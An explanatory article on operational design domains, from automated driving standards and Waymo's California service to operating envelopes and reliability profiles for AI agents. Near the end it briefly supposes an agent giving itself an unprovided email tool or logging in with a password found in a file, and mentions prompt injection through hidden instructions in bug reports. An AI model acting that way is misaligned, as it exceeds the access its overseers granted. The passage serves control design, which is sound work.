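# Operational design domains and operating envelopes for AI agents

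## What is an operational design domain in automated driving?

An operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions under which engineers have designed an automated system to act on its own. The term comes from automated driving, where the conditions include the area, the type of road, the speed, the weather and the time of day. A maker that limits a car's domain to dry motorways makes no claim that the car can drive itself on wet ones. Engineers, standards groups and regulators are now adapting the idea to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions in software. Agents work with files, accounts and permissions, but most of the vocabulary for their limits still comes from automated driving.

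### The SAE definition and one real service

Most of the field draws on J3016, a document that SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries, first issued in January 2014 and last revised in April 2021. The 2021 revision, *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, describes six levels of driving automation, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). It defines an operational design domain as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system" or one of its features "is specifically designed to function", as quoted in Shakeri (2024), *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*. SAE's examples include restrictions related to weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

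"Specifically designed" means that engineers define the domain in advance by the conditions they intend the system to handle, not by where the car happened to cope. Each domain belongs to a particular system or feature, so a single car can have a parking feature and a motorway feature with different domains.

The robotaxi company Waymo has to describe its domain to the authorities in California. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covers freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at every speed limit, at every hour, and in all rain and fog. The only explicit weather exclusion is driverless operation while there is widespread snow or ice on the roadway. The domain covers two regions, one in northern and one in southern California, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) last enlarged on 21 November 2025. KALW's *California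 DMV approves expanded testing areas for Waymos* (2025) lists Alameda, Marin, Napa, Sacramento and Santa Clara among the counties in the northern region. The southern region reaches the Mexican border.

By late November 2026 the cars could use much less than this. On 11 November the DMV barred driverless Waymos from every freeway in the state because cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (CBS News) quotes the agency's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo's robotaxis had started using California freeways in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 and resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). After the DMV's order, Waymo also took its cars off freeways in its other markets.

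On 18 November, Waymos blocked streets flooded by rain in San Francisco, and the company paused its service there, as Engadget reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). It paused service again on 23 November, across the whole Bay Area, ahead of forecast storms. The Los Angeles Times, in *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026), adds that Waymo is still testing its cars in snow, although it opened in Denver in September.

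Under its statement, Waymo may change what it calls "operating parameters" for some or all of its cars, by time of day, road feature, weather or area. The approved domain is therefore an outer limit, and the cars may operate in only part of it on any given day.

### The driving task and its fallback

J3016 defines four more terms that are used with the operational design domain. ISO, the international standards body, publishes a technically equivalent text jointly with SAE, and iTeh Standards reprints the definitions from that text in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

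The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic: steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It does not include deciding whether, when or where to travel, so someone other than the driving system sets the destination.

The *fallback* is the response when the system can no longer do this because something relevant has broken or the car has left its domain. A person takes over, or the person or the system brings the car to a *minimal risk condition*, which J3016 defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A *request to intervene* is an alert from the system that a person should take over.

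Who has to respond depends on the level of automation. At Level 3, a person must stay ready to take over. In one J3016 example, a feature that drives by itself in freeway traffic jams reaches a crash scene it cannot handle and issues a request to intervene, and the person steers around the wreck. At Level 4, the system must be able to reach the minimal risk condition without anyone's help. J3016 gives the example of a driverless car in a city centre that suffers a failure, switches on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for assistance. SAE treats driving and fallback as separate functions, and a system that can drive well inside its domain may still be unable to bring itself to a safe stop.

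The level describes only how the human and the system divide these roles, so a shuttle on one fixed route and a taxi on city streets and freeways can both be Level 4. Evidence that the shuttle is safe applies only to the conditions on its route, so a safety claim about a vehicle means little until its maker has stated the domain.

Under guidance from the University of York, a developer should show that the vehicle is safe within its defined operating conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. A developer who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within those conditions may have to narrow them. The California DMV requires most manufacturers to test for at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain" before they apply for a deployment permit. On a plain reading, a company that wanted approval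 for fog and freeways could not complete all those miles in the suburbs on clear days.

### How engineers write a domain down

Two standards supply a common vocabulary for describing the conditions a vehicle can handle. BSI, the British standards body, published PAS 1883 in 2020, and it informed an international standard, ISO 34503, published in August 2023. Both sort the attributes of the surroundings into three top-level groups. *Scenery* covers fixed features, such as roads and junctions. *Environmental conditions* include weather and light. *Dynamic elements* are the other road users and the motion of the vehicle itself. Whoever specifies a domain writes down the permitted values for each attribute.

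The table does this for one attribute per group. The motorway system combines road and weather limits from an example by ASAM, an association that writes technical standards for the car industry, with a speed limit from an example by Shakeri. Waymo arranged its statement under the headings of California's regulation, but the entries fit the same groups.

| Group | Attribute | Motorway system | Waymo in California, late November 2026 |
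|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | Four-lane divided motorway only | All types except freeways |
| Environmental conditions | Weather | Dry only | All rain and fog; no widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Dynamic elements | Speed of the vehicle | Up to 60 km/h | Any speed limit |

BSI reissued PAS 1883 on 13 March 2025, according to en-standard.eu's *PAS 1883:2025 Operational design domain* (2025). It changed the document from a specification into a guide to ISO 34503. BSI removed what the international standard had superseded and added examples, as it explains in *PAS 1883:2025* (2025). The new edition also has further attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, as BSI notes in *PAS 1883:2025 Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025).

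The April 2021 edition of J3016 is still current. A revision of the joint ISO/SAE text began in August 2023, according to the project entry in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* from DIN, the German standards body, but it has not yet replaced that edition. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use J3016. They found that it remains the prevalent taxonomy but does not match what its audience understands and needs. They want it revised, though they concede that a clearly better scheme is hard to propose.

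### The domain on paper and the conditions on the road

Shakeri objects to calling these vocabularies "ODD taxonomies" because they list features of the world, such as road types and weather. An operational design domain describes one system and changes whenever its engineers change a sensor or a design decision. He uses a separate term, *operational domain*, for the world, and relates the two domains using elementary set theory.

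Take a list of attributes, each with a set of possible values $D_1, D_2, \dots, D_n$. The operational domain is the set of all combinations of those values:

$$\mathrm{OD} = D_1 \times D_2 \times \dots \times D_n$$

A specification is a finite list of statements about the attributes, such as "road type = motorway", that must all be true. The operational design domain is the set of combinations of attribute values that satisfy the specification, so it is a subset of the operational domain. At any moment the vehicle is in exactly one combination, which Shakeri calls the *current operational domain*. Monitoring the domain means repeatedly checking whether the current combination is in the operational design domain.

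His running example is a system for motorways without pedestrians. Suppose road type has three values (motorway, regional, rural) and pedestrian presence has two (yes, no). Of the six possible combinations, the specification permits only (motorway, no). If another car breaks down and its driver gets out and walks along the carriageway, the combination becomes (motorway, yes). This is outside the design domain, even though the automated car is still on the motorway and has not malfunctioned.

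A vehicle can meet conditions outside its operational design domain. The domain covers every condition only at Level 5, where the specification excludes nothing.

The example also limits the car's speed to 60 km/h. This condition differs from the one about pedestrians because a car can brake to return to the permitted speed but can't remove a pedestrian from the road. The formula for the example also has a small error. It requires a speed *below* 60 km/h, although the English sentence allows speeds "up to" 60, so it wrongly excludes a car traveling at exactly 60. The difference wouldn't hurt anyone, but a monitoring program has to treat exactly 60 as either inside or outside the domain, while ordinary prose can leave this unclear.

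A specification can also omit an attribute. For this case, Shakeri proposes a default he calls the permissive assumption, which lets the system operate at every value of an attribute the specification does not mention. Waymo's statement has no entry for standing water or construction closures, and it accepts all rain, fog "and other conditions". Under the permissive assumption, its domain includes flooded streets and closed freeway lanes. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some had driven into flooded roads in Texas. In June, it recalled nearly 3,900 because its software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones.

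A vehicle can therefore meet conditions that its specification excludes, like the pedestrian on the motorway, and a specification can permit conditions that the system cannot handle, like the flooded street. If unmentioned conditions were forbidden instead of permitted, the flooded street would be excluded. But the vehicles could not drive anywhere, since nobody can list every attribute of a street. Shakeri leaves room for intermediate assumptions that restrict only some unmentioned attributes, but does not develop them.

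### Agents, tools, harnesses and deployments

A *language model* is a program that takes in text and produces more text. By itself, it changes nothing outside the conversation. An *AI agent* is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out, reads the result and chooses again until the task is done or something stops it.

The agent acts through *tools*, which do for it roughly what sensors, steering and brakes do for a car. A tool is any function, program or interface that an agent uses to read or change something outside itself, such as a mailbox search, a command line or a payment system.

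The *harness* is the software around the model. It runs the loop, passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. Because every request goes through the harness, it can also block requests.

A *deployment* is one agent as installed, with a particular model version, harness, set of tools, credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems) and environment. Suppose two companies use the same model. One lets it read the office calendar and suggest meeting times, and the other gives it a command line and the key to a database of customer orders. A test of the first agent provides almost no evidence about the safety of the second. Shakeri's remark about sensors also applies here. If the second company adds a tool or moves to a newer version of the model, it has a different system and must determine again under which conditions that system is fit to act alone.

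## Which conditions would define an operational design domain for a software agent?

Conditions such as rain and road junctions don't apply to an agent that edits files, so engineers need another vocabulary to define its domain. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed one for AI systems in general, including models that companies put to many different uses. The security firm Trail of Bits published the paper in March 2023, and it appeared on the preprint server arXiv in June 2026.

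### Khlaaf's five categories

Khlaaf starts from engineering risk assessment, in which a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and its risk combines the probability of the hazard with the severity of the harm. Nobody can estimate either for a system with no stated use. For example, a wrong answer about a drug dose is harmless in a pub quiz but may kill someone on a hospital ward. She argues that most AI audits examine a model's general properties and ignore the envelope in which it will operate. A general model has so many possible uses that the assessment becomes intractable. Aviation authorities avoid this problem because they certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

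She also separates safety from alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue human goals and values. A system can do exactly what its makers intended and still hurt someone. Her categories therefore cover the people and things a system could harm, as well as the conditions in which it works.

The *application/domain* is the field of use. Khlaaf lists 17 examples, from arts and culture to security and defence, and wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model.

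The *users/agents* here are all humans. They include end users, the owners of the model and the data, the people the data describes, and the workers who label it. Khlaaf distinguishes nine roles for a "human in the loop", because companies often claim that a person oversees a system without explaining what that person should do.

The *vector* is the part of the system through which harm can enter or spread. It may be a sensor, the data, the model, the surrounding software, the interface, or the way a company distributes and maintains the system.

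*Protected characteristics* include age, disability, race and religion. Khlaaf gives them their own category because most harms researchers have identified fall disproportionately on protected groups. *Assets* are things an organisation could lose, such as computing power, data, tools, staff and money.

An assessor fills in all five categories for each hazard. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a program that looks for skin cancer in images was trained on data in which some groups of people are missing or poorly represented. She fills in the categories as "human health", "end user", "training data", "race" and "data". The program could miss cancers on non-white skin. Khlaaf rates the hazard 2B, meaning critical severity and probable occurrence, on a scale from a US military standard. She says the method for estimating such probabilities is outside the paper's scope.

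Khlaaf's categories help an assessor find hazards, but they don't define a boundary. "Race" and "money" have no permitted range, so a monitoring program could not check the current situation against them. Shakeri would call this a vocabulary for describing the world, not an operational design domain. Khlaaf also wrote before companies routinely gave language models tools. Her list includes "tooling" as an asset to protect, but it has no category for which tools a system may use, with what permissions, or how fast.

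Larsen's *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance* summarises a later list, from a World Economic Forum white paper, that fits agents more closely. It describes an agent by its function, role, predictability, autonomy, authority, use case and environment. Khlaaf's list lacks authority, which means the agent's permissions and system access. A robot vacuum cleaner has little authority and works in simple surroundings, while a personal assistant program may reach sensitive data in several systems. But "simple" and "complex" are still not values that software can check.

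### Driving conditions and their software counterparts

Another approach is to take each condition that defines a car's domain and look for its counterpart in software. The table does this for an invented deployment in which a company uses an agent to fix bugs in its online shop's code. The code sits in a *repository*, a store that records every change. The agent works on a *branch*, a separate copy that does not affect the shop until a person merges it. The figures in the last column are illustrations, not recommendations.

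| Driving condition | Agent counterpart | Measurable variable | Bug-fixing agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Systems and accounts within reach | List of systems, with read or write access to each | Write: one branch of the repository. Read: the bug tracker. Nothing else |
| Weather | State and quality of inputs | Partial: error rate of tools, age of data, share of tests that pass. None for whether a text is clear or true | All tests pass at the start, except those for the reported bug; tool errors below 5% |
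| Traffic | Users and other agents | Number and identity of accounts that can write to what the agent reads | Twelve named employees; no other agents |
| Speed | Rate and spending | Actions per minute; money per task | 20 commands a minute; $15 per bug |
| Time of day | Change freezes and session length | Calendar; minutes since the start | No edits during a freeze; two hours at most |
| No counterpart | Kind of task | None | "Routine bug fixes" |

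Place is a condition that carries over well to software agents. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025), a paper on building agent environments automatically, treats every tool call as an operation on an underlying database. It labels each function as either a read, which retrieves or inspects something, or a write, which changes the state of the database. With the same labels, a company could let its agent read in many places and write in only one. A command line complicates this, because a single function ("run this command") can list the files in a folder or delete them. The company would have to label individual commands or restrict the account under which they run.

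Weather is a much poorer match for the conditions a software agent faces. A harness can count failed tool calls or check the age of a file, just as a gauge can measure rainfall on any street. But nothing measures in advance whether a bug report is wrong about what the customer clicked, and a report can be wrong even when it arrives on time and in perfect order.

For traffic, it matters who controls the other participants as well as how many there are. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), sorts deployments into three tiers: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. A company can specify its tier in the domain. The invented agent belongs in the first tier. If the company later let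 it negotiate with suppliers' agents on the open internet, the company could no longer apply many of the controls.

Speed, spending and session length depend on the agent's conduct, but a change freeze is a condition of its surroundings. During a freeze, a company forbids changes to its live software, for example before a holiday sale. A harness can slow an agent to 20 commands a minute, much as a car can brake to 60 km/h, but it cannot correct a misleading bug report. An *operating envelope* combines the operational design domain with the permitted actions and the limits on amount, rate and duration.

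The task, in the last row, has no matching driving condition. J3016 leaves the choice of destination outside the driving task, and a car drives to a hospital in much the same way as to a cinema. But an agent's task determines what work it does. On the same branch and with the same permissions, the agent could correct a misspelt label or rewrite the way the shop calculates refunds. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) lists four things that make an agent's environment more complex: the range of tasks and domains, the presence of several stakeholders, a long time horizon and unexpected changes. Stakeholders resemble traffic, the time horizon resembles session length, and unexpected changes resemble the weather. The range of tasks has no equivalent on the road, and it may be the most important condition.

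### The whole system or its learned component

An aircraft system may contain one learned component among many conventional ones, so aviation regulators have had to decide whether a domain describes the whole system or only that component. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2024) defines a domain for each in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The *operational domain* is the conditions under which the whole system is designed to function. The *operational design domain* covers only the learned component, meaning the machine-learning model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs.

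These names can confuse readers from the car industry. Car makers' "operational design domain" corresponds to EASA's "operational domain" (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*). But Shakeri uses "operational domain" for every condition that the world can present.

The component's domain needs more detail than the system's because engineers use it to select training data and to check that the data represent the conditions the component will meet. For a system with a camera, EASA's examples of parameters that engineers might add are brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The component's ranges can be narrower than the system's, for example if the model performs well enough only in better weather. In exceptional cases they can be wider, to improve the model's performance. The range for one parameter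 may also depend on another parameter, so a list of separate limits can describe the domain inaccurately.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) builds domains from data and contrasts this with the scenarios that engineers of self-driving cars use. Because EASA sets objectives for both of its domains without prescribing a method, Werner and colleagues propose a table-based format. They tried it on a system that helps pilots avoid collisions and uses neural networks to compress a large body of precalculated data. They report that the resulting component domain is more detailed than earlier ones for the same use.

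In an AI agent, the learned component is the language model and the whole system is the deployment. A domain for the model alone might list the programming languages and text lengths it handles well. But the company that installs an agent usually did not train the model and cannot inspect the training data, so it could not write the component's domain the way EASA intends. Such a domain would also omit most of the conditions in the table, since a model by itself has no accounts, spending limit or calendar.

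An agent's domain should therefore describe the deployment. This agrees with SAE's usage and with a 2026 paper in which EASA ties assurance to a system's "declared operational domain". The company can still narrow the domain based on what it knows about the model. If tests show that the model often makes mistakes in an old programming language, the company can exclude files in that language or have the harness pass them to a person.

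EASA also defines an *allocation scheme*, the full set of tasks that either the human or the system could perform, and an *allocation pattern*, the set assigned to the system at a given moment. A system that manages altitude might have access to the flaps and thrust, but to nothing unrelated to altitude. It might adjust only speed in cruise, and also control the flaps in the initial climb. The bug-fixing agent's scheme could consist of editing, testing and proposing changes, with only testing permitted during a change freeze.

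However, the concept paper would not cover most current agents. It excludes systems with full authority to make and carry out decisions. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Reid and colleagues credit such techniques with much of the recent progress in agents. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It opened them to three months of public consultation in late 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

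### Objections to the comparison

The most serious objection to the table is that much of an agent's domain depends on meaning. Whether a bug fix is "routine" depends on what the code does for the business, and two developers may disagree. Engineers can reply that they already work with such conditions. EASA, for example, accepts that some parameters need a "semantic approach", especially in computer vision, and wants experts to review elements that designers define by meaning, such as airspace structure.

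That helps with writing the domain but not much with monitoring it. Experts can agree in advance on what counts as routine, but the harness must classify each new bug report without them. The company could instead set a countable limit, such as 50 changed lines in one folder. This would stop a rewrite of the refund system but allow a one-line change that switches off the payment check.

The company also cannot list every task in advance, because employees will report bugs that nobody foresaw. Khlaaf would answer that the company should assess one application at a time instead of waiting for someone to evaluate the model on every conceivable task. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents, which have broadly applicable tools for an open-ended set of tasks, from domain-specific agents, which have a fixed scope and only the tools relevant to it.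 An agent that only rebooks flights is domain-specific, and its designers could list nearly all of its tasks. A coding agent fits neither category well, because it has a narrow purpose but also a command line that can do almost anything.

EASA distinguishes outliers from novelties. An *outlier* falls outside the range of at least one stated parameter. A *novelty* satisfies every stated parameter, but would have fallen outside the domain if its description had properly included at least one more. Waymo's flooded streets look like novelties. Engineers can revise the domain after a novelty, but that doesn't protect a car that has already driven into the water.

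A harness can refuse a software agent every tool, account and network address that is not on its list. A default this strict would keep a car off the road, but it can work for software. The company can therefore limit what the agent can access, even though the agent's tasks remain open-ended.

An agent can also change the environment that its domain describes. The bug-fixing agent might write a script that sends emails, giving itself a tool that nobody provided. It might find a password in an old file and log in to a second system. Shakeri's formula takes a fixed list of attributes and values, but an agent can add to both during a single session. EASA limits its guidance to models that stay frozen after approval. Freezing the model would not solve this problem, because the agent's files and stored notes can still change.

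The best approach is to check the domain before every action, not just at the start, and to put the boundary where the agent cannot change it. If the agent's account has no permission to send email, a script it writes to send email will fail. A password the agent finds in a file is harder to deal with, because it belongs to a different account with its own permissions. The company would also have to block connections to the system that the password opens, or keep passwords out of files the agent can read.

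Finally, inputs may be deliberately hostile, unlike the rain that a car's software must handle. For example, a person who files a bug report can hide instructions in it for the agent to follow. Khlaaf's framework can cover such attacks because she allows assessors to treat a security threat as a kind of hazard and record it alongside accidents. EASA similarly includes adversarial cases among the adverse conditions in which a component should maintain its performance.

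Neither approach supplies a probability. Past frequency is a poor guide to future attacks, because an attacker can try many inputs, find one that works and send it repeatedly. The company can check who wrote an input more easily than it can estimate a probability, so the traffic row of the table counts the accounts that can write to what the agent reads. With twelve named employees on the list, a stranger's bug report falls outside the domain even if it is accurate, but an employee's report falls inside it even if the employee has pasted in a stranger's email.

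## How is an agent's operating envelope written down so that it can be tested?

A tester has to know in advance which observation would show that an agent has left its operating envelope. MLCommons (2025), a non-profit consortium that builds AI benchmarks, put this problem to experts in practical terms by asking which evaluations they would need if they had to approve the launch of an agent that could place an order or issue a refund.

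For example, a British online shop might use such an agent to handle complaints and let it refund up to £50 per order and £1,000 per day. That description might be enough for a staff memo, but it doesn't specify whose orders the agent may read or what should happen when someone asks for £51.

### The claim in an Agent Reliability Profile

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026) proposes a standard form for such specifications. Its lead author, Michael Hsu, is a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks. Hsu and colleagues object that each company describes its agents' limits in its own vocabulary, so outsiders have to rely on the company's judgement. The working group behind the proposal also advised international financial regulators, in MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), not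 to rely on a single, unbounded claim that a system is "safe".

An Agent Reliability Profile covers one deployment and makes one claim, that the agent functions reliably within its "operating boundary". For a deployment $D$, the boundary has five elements:

$$S(D) = (T, O, A^+, A^-, C)$$

$T$ is the autonomy tier, which specifies how much the agent does without a person and who takes over when it cannot continue. $O$ is the operational design domain, which includes the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. $A^+$ is the set of permitted classes of action and $A^-$ is the set of prohibited ones. $C$ is the control envelope, meaning the safeguards around the agent, such as spending caps and logs. These elements cover the operating envelope as defined earlier and add the tier and the safeguards. The issued Profile also contains the evidence, the pass-or-fail conditions,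 the period of validity and the issuer's identity.

The table specifies the refund agent in this form and gives one observation per element that would falsify the claim.

| Element | Refund agent (invented) | Observation that would falsify the claim |
|---|---|---|
| $T$, autonomy tier | T3: settles complaints alone within its limits and hands the rest to staff | Staff leave the cases it hands over unanswered |
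| $O$, operational design domain | Complaints that goods arrived damaged or never arrived. Logged-in customers in Britain. Their orders, their delivery records and the refund policy. 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., when staff are on duty | The agent refunds a customer who has simply changed their mind |
| $A^+$, permitted actions | Read those records; reply to the customer; refund to the original payment method; open a ticket for staff | The agent's account can also cancel orders, even if it has never cancelled one |
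| $A^-$, prohibited actions | Read card numbers or other customers' orders; refund to any other account; issue store credit; change orders, prices or its own limits | In a test, the agent tries to send a refund to a different card, even if software blocks the attempt |
| $C$, control envelope | Caps of £50 per order and £1,000 per day; a log of every tool call; a stop switch for staff | The policy mentions the daily cap, but nobody has switched it on in the payment system |

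The tiers resemble SAE's levels of driving automation. A T0 agent only reads or suggests, and a T1 agent helps with single actions that a person starts. At T2 it carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every material action. At T3 it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. At T4 it acts without approval, and the system must bring itself to a tested safe state. A deployment whose limits or fallback nobody has specified gets the status U, for "unprofiled".

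An agent's tier depends on what people actually do, even if its settings specify a different tier. If the log of a T2 agent shows that staff approve everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues reclassify the agent as T3. Testers can check for reflexive approval by mixing harmless but wrong proposals in with the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. They block the planted proposals before they take effect. At T3 the handover to a person is the weak point, so testers measure how long someone takes to acknowledge a case and take control of it. This is why the refund agent runs only during staff hours.

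The domain is the only element without a closed list of options. The draft lists 52 candidate use cases in finance, from dispute resolution to tax-loss harvesting, and more are expected. The control envelope draws on a catalogue of 55 controls. Some, such as refusing out-of-scope work, depend on the model complying, while others, such as a cap on transactions, work whatever the model does.

The prohibited set is needed to rule out specific actions within the permitted classes, which are broad. Actions outside those classes are already covered, because the claim fails if the agent's account can do any of them. In one of the draft's worked examples, a coding agent may read code but may not access secrets, such as passwords, although both are forms of reading. The refund agent likewise needs a ban on reading card numbers, since it has permission to read orders.

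### Twelve classes of action

The draft sorts actions into twelve classes, which it grades by reversibility and consequence. The last column applies them to the shop.

| Class | Examples | Reversibility | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Query transactions, search policy | Not applicable | The customer's own records and the refund policy |
| A2 Analyse | Score, simulate, reconcile | Not applicable | Yes |
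| A3 Draft for a person | Emails, memos, code | Full | No |
| A4 Recommend or route | Suggest a decision, escalate a case | Full | Yes |
| A5 Write internally | Case notes, tickets | Reversible | Tickets for staff |
| A6 Commit internally | Merge code, close a case | Semi-reversible | No |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse | Replies to the customer |
| A8 Bounded transaction | Block a card, trade within a cancellation window | Partial | No |
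| A9 Move funds | Execute a payment, release a wire transfer | Irreversible | Refunds within the caps |
| A10 Regulatory filing | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect | No |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy software | Irreversible, and increases risk | No |
| A12 Delegate | Create sub-agents, grant credentials | Extends the agent's own capabilities | No |

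Reversibility does not fully explain the order, since external messages are "hard to reverse" but come before bounded transactions, which are partly reversible. Reading has no rating because the draft leaves data theft and leakage out of scope, although leaking a customer list is irreversible. The draft partly compensates with a separate entry for data sensitivity.

The refund itself is hard to classify. It executes a payment, so it seems to belong in A9. But if the shop held every refund for an hour so that staff could cancel it, A8 would fit better. Adding a more consequential class ordinarily voids a Profile, so if the shop classified its refunds as A8 and later dropped the waiting period, it would need a new Profile. Hsu and colleagues expect committees to spend time on such cases, and in the first phase of their plan they check whether two institutions describe the same deployment in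 the same words.

### Three levels of assurance

A Profile keeps the same form even if the evidence behind it improves. For a Level 1 (*Asserted*) Profile, the company compiles its own documents and settings and a named owner signs the result, but nobody runs the agent. For a Level 2 (*Validated*) Profile, the company tests the agent in its own environment. For a Level 3 (*Verified*) Profile, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests and signs a report.

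Suppose the shop's policy caps refunds at £50, but its payment account allows £500. An Asserted Profile would record the conflict between the two limits. A Validated Profile would require the shop to request a £60 refund from the agent and check whether the refund goes through. A Verified Profile would require an outside firm to run the same test.

A company can reach different levels for the tier, the domain, the actions and the controls. The headline level is the lowest of them:

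$$L_{\text{headline}} = \min\{L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C\}$$

If an outside firm has verified the refund caps but nobody has tested how staff handle the cases they receive, the shop can claim only Level 1.

A Profile may also carry the label *Benchmarked* if an independent assessor has run the agent in a shared environment with hidden scenarios that change over time. Companies can compare these results, but the shared environment differs from the one in which each agent works. MLCommons has another scheme, a "maturity ladder" for products, which is used to assess whether an agent for a task such as airline booking will stay within its supported tasks. Under the Profile, a good product result is useful evidence but cannot replace testing the deployment.

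One successful run proves little, because an agent may respond differently to the same request. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that agents that can solve a task often fail to do so consistently. It also found that agents tend to choose similar types of action from run to run but vary the order. Order matters for the shop's agent, which should read the delivery record before it pays.

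The draft lists how many runs a test needs as an open research question. If the agent handles a certain complaint correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). After $n$ independent runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence, or one complaint in a hundred after 300 runs.

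The Profile is still a proposal. The draft reports no trial on a real deployment, and no company appears to have published one by late November 2026. The working group includes several banks, so some of the firms that outsiders would judge by these Profiles are helping to design them. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that companies have an incentive to classify their agents favourably, and they want to use pilots to test whether their countermeasures are sufficient. There are no rules yet for who counts as an independent assessor.

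There is some demand for a common format. In March 2026, two US banking associations asked a federal standards centre for a "nutrition label" for agents, with a standard set of facts and an extra layer for riskier uses (*ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The draft also presents the Profile as a response to a gap in US supervision, but ABA Banking Journal reported on 4 November that the regulator Hsu once led has since released guidance for its examiners on banks' use of AI.

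### When a Profile lapses

A Profile has an expiry date and a list of changes that void it earlier. These normally include a new domain, a more consequential class of action, the loss of a critical control, new access, new ways for agents to delegate work to each other, and any change of model or harness that could alter the behaviour the tests measured. The draft's two worked examples last for one month or until a material change. If the shop's supplier released a new model version every fortnight, the shop could spend a lot of time retesting.

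This arrangement doesn't suit companies whose staff build large numbers of agents on a shared platform. The payments company Stripe has a platform that connects agents to more than a thousand skills and tools, and the bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents. For such platforms, the draft proposes a separate *Platform Baseline Profile* that sets upper limits for every session. No session may exceed a stated autonomy tier without passing a defined check. Software must make all other classes of action unavailable, and a written prohibition is not enough. No session may reach data outside its authorised context.

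One counterexample falsifies the whole baseline claim. Each agent on the platform still has its own Profile, which inherits the platform's controls and becomes void if the baseline does. If the shop built its refund agent on a platform and a colleague's marketing agent exceeded the platform's ceiling, the refund agent would lose its Profile too, even if it had never made a mistake. This is harsh but reasonable, since both agents depend on the same controls. A valid baseline is no evidence that any particular agent does its work well.

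### The World Economic Forum's authorisation record

*AI Agents in Action*, a playbook the World Economic Forum published with the consultancy Capgemini in May 2026, proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). An ACAP is an organisation's own written permission for an agent to act in one workflow, whereas Hsu's Profile is meant to give outsiders evidence. The same agent can therefore have several ACAPs, as Duet points out in *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*.

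An ACAP has seven sections, which record the agent's identity and scope, its operating context, its authority, its controls, the evidence from evaluations, a log of incidents and changes, and the sign-offs with renewal dates. The authority section sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. The shop could allow refunds up to £50, require a staff member's approval between £50 and £200, and forbid anything larger. For each action with serious consequences, the shop would also record whether the action is reversible, which check comes first and who approves it.

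The deployment owner is accountable for the agent's results, and a risk owner approves the authority it receives. Both must approve the draft before engineers implement it and sign before the agent goes live. Riskier deployments may also need signatures from security or compliance staff.

The ACAP requires engineers to show through tests that nobody can bypass the controls in normal operation and that the agent repeatedly meets the thresholds for its level of risk. But the organisation chooses the tests and thresholds, and no outsider has to repeat the tests. The shop could set a lenient pass mark, meet it and have a complete ACAP. A Verified Profile adds this outside check but doesn't set the pass marks either. Both of the draft's worked examples require the agent to recognise the edge of its domain at a rate above a "mandatory threshold", but neither gives a number.

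Authorisation also does not ensure that an agent does its job well. Duet describes Mona, an agent that the start-up Andon Labs put in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona ordered large quantities of supplies that did not match the menu it had designed. Duet attributes such failures to unclear boundaries and weak oversight. A spending cap would have limited the waste, but an agent with permission to buy supplies can still buy the wrong ones while staying within its scope.

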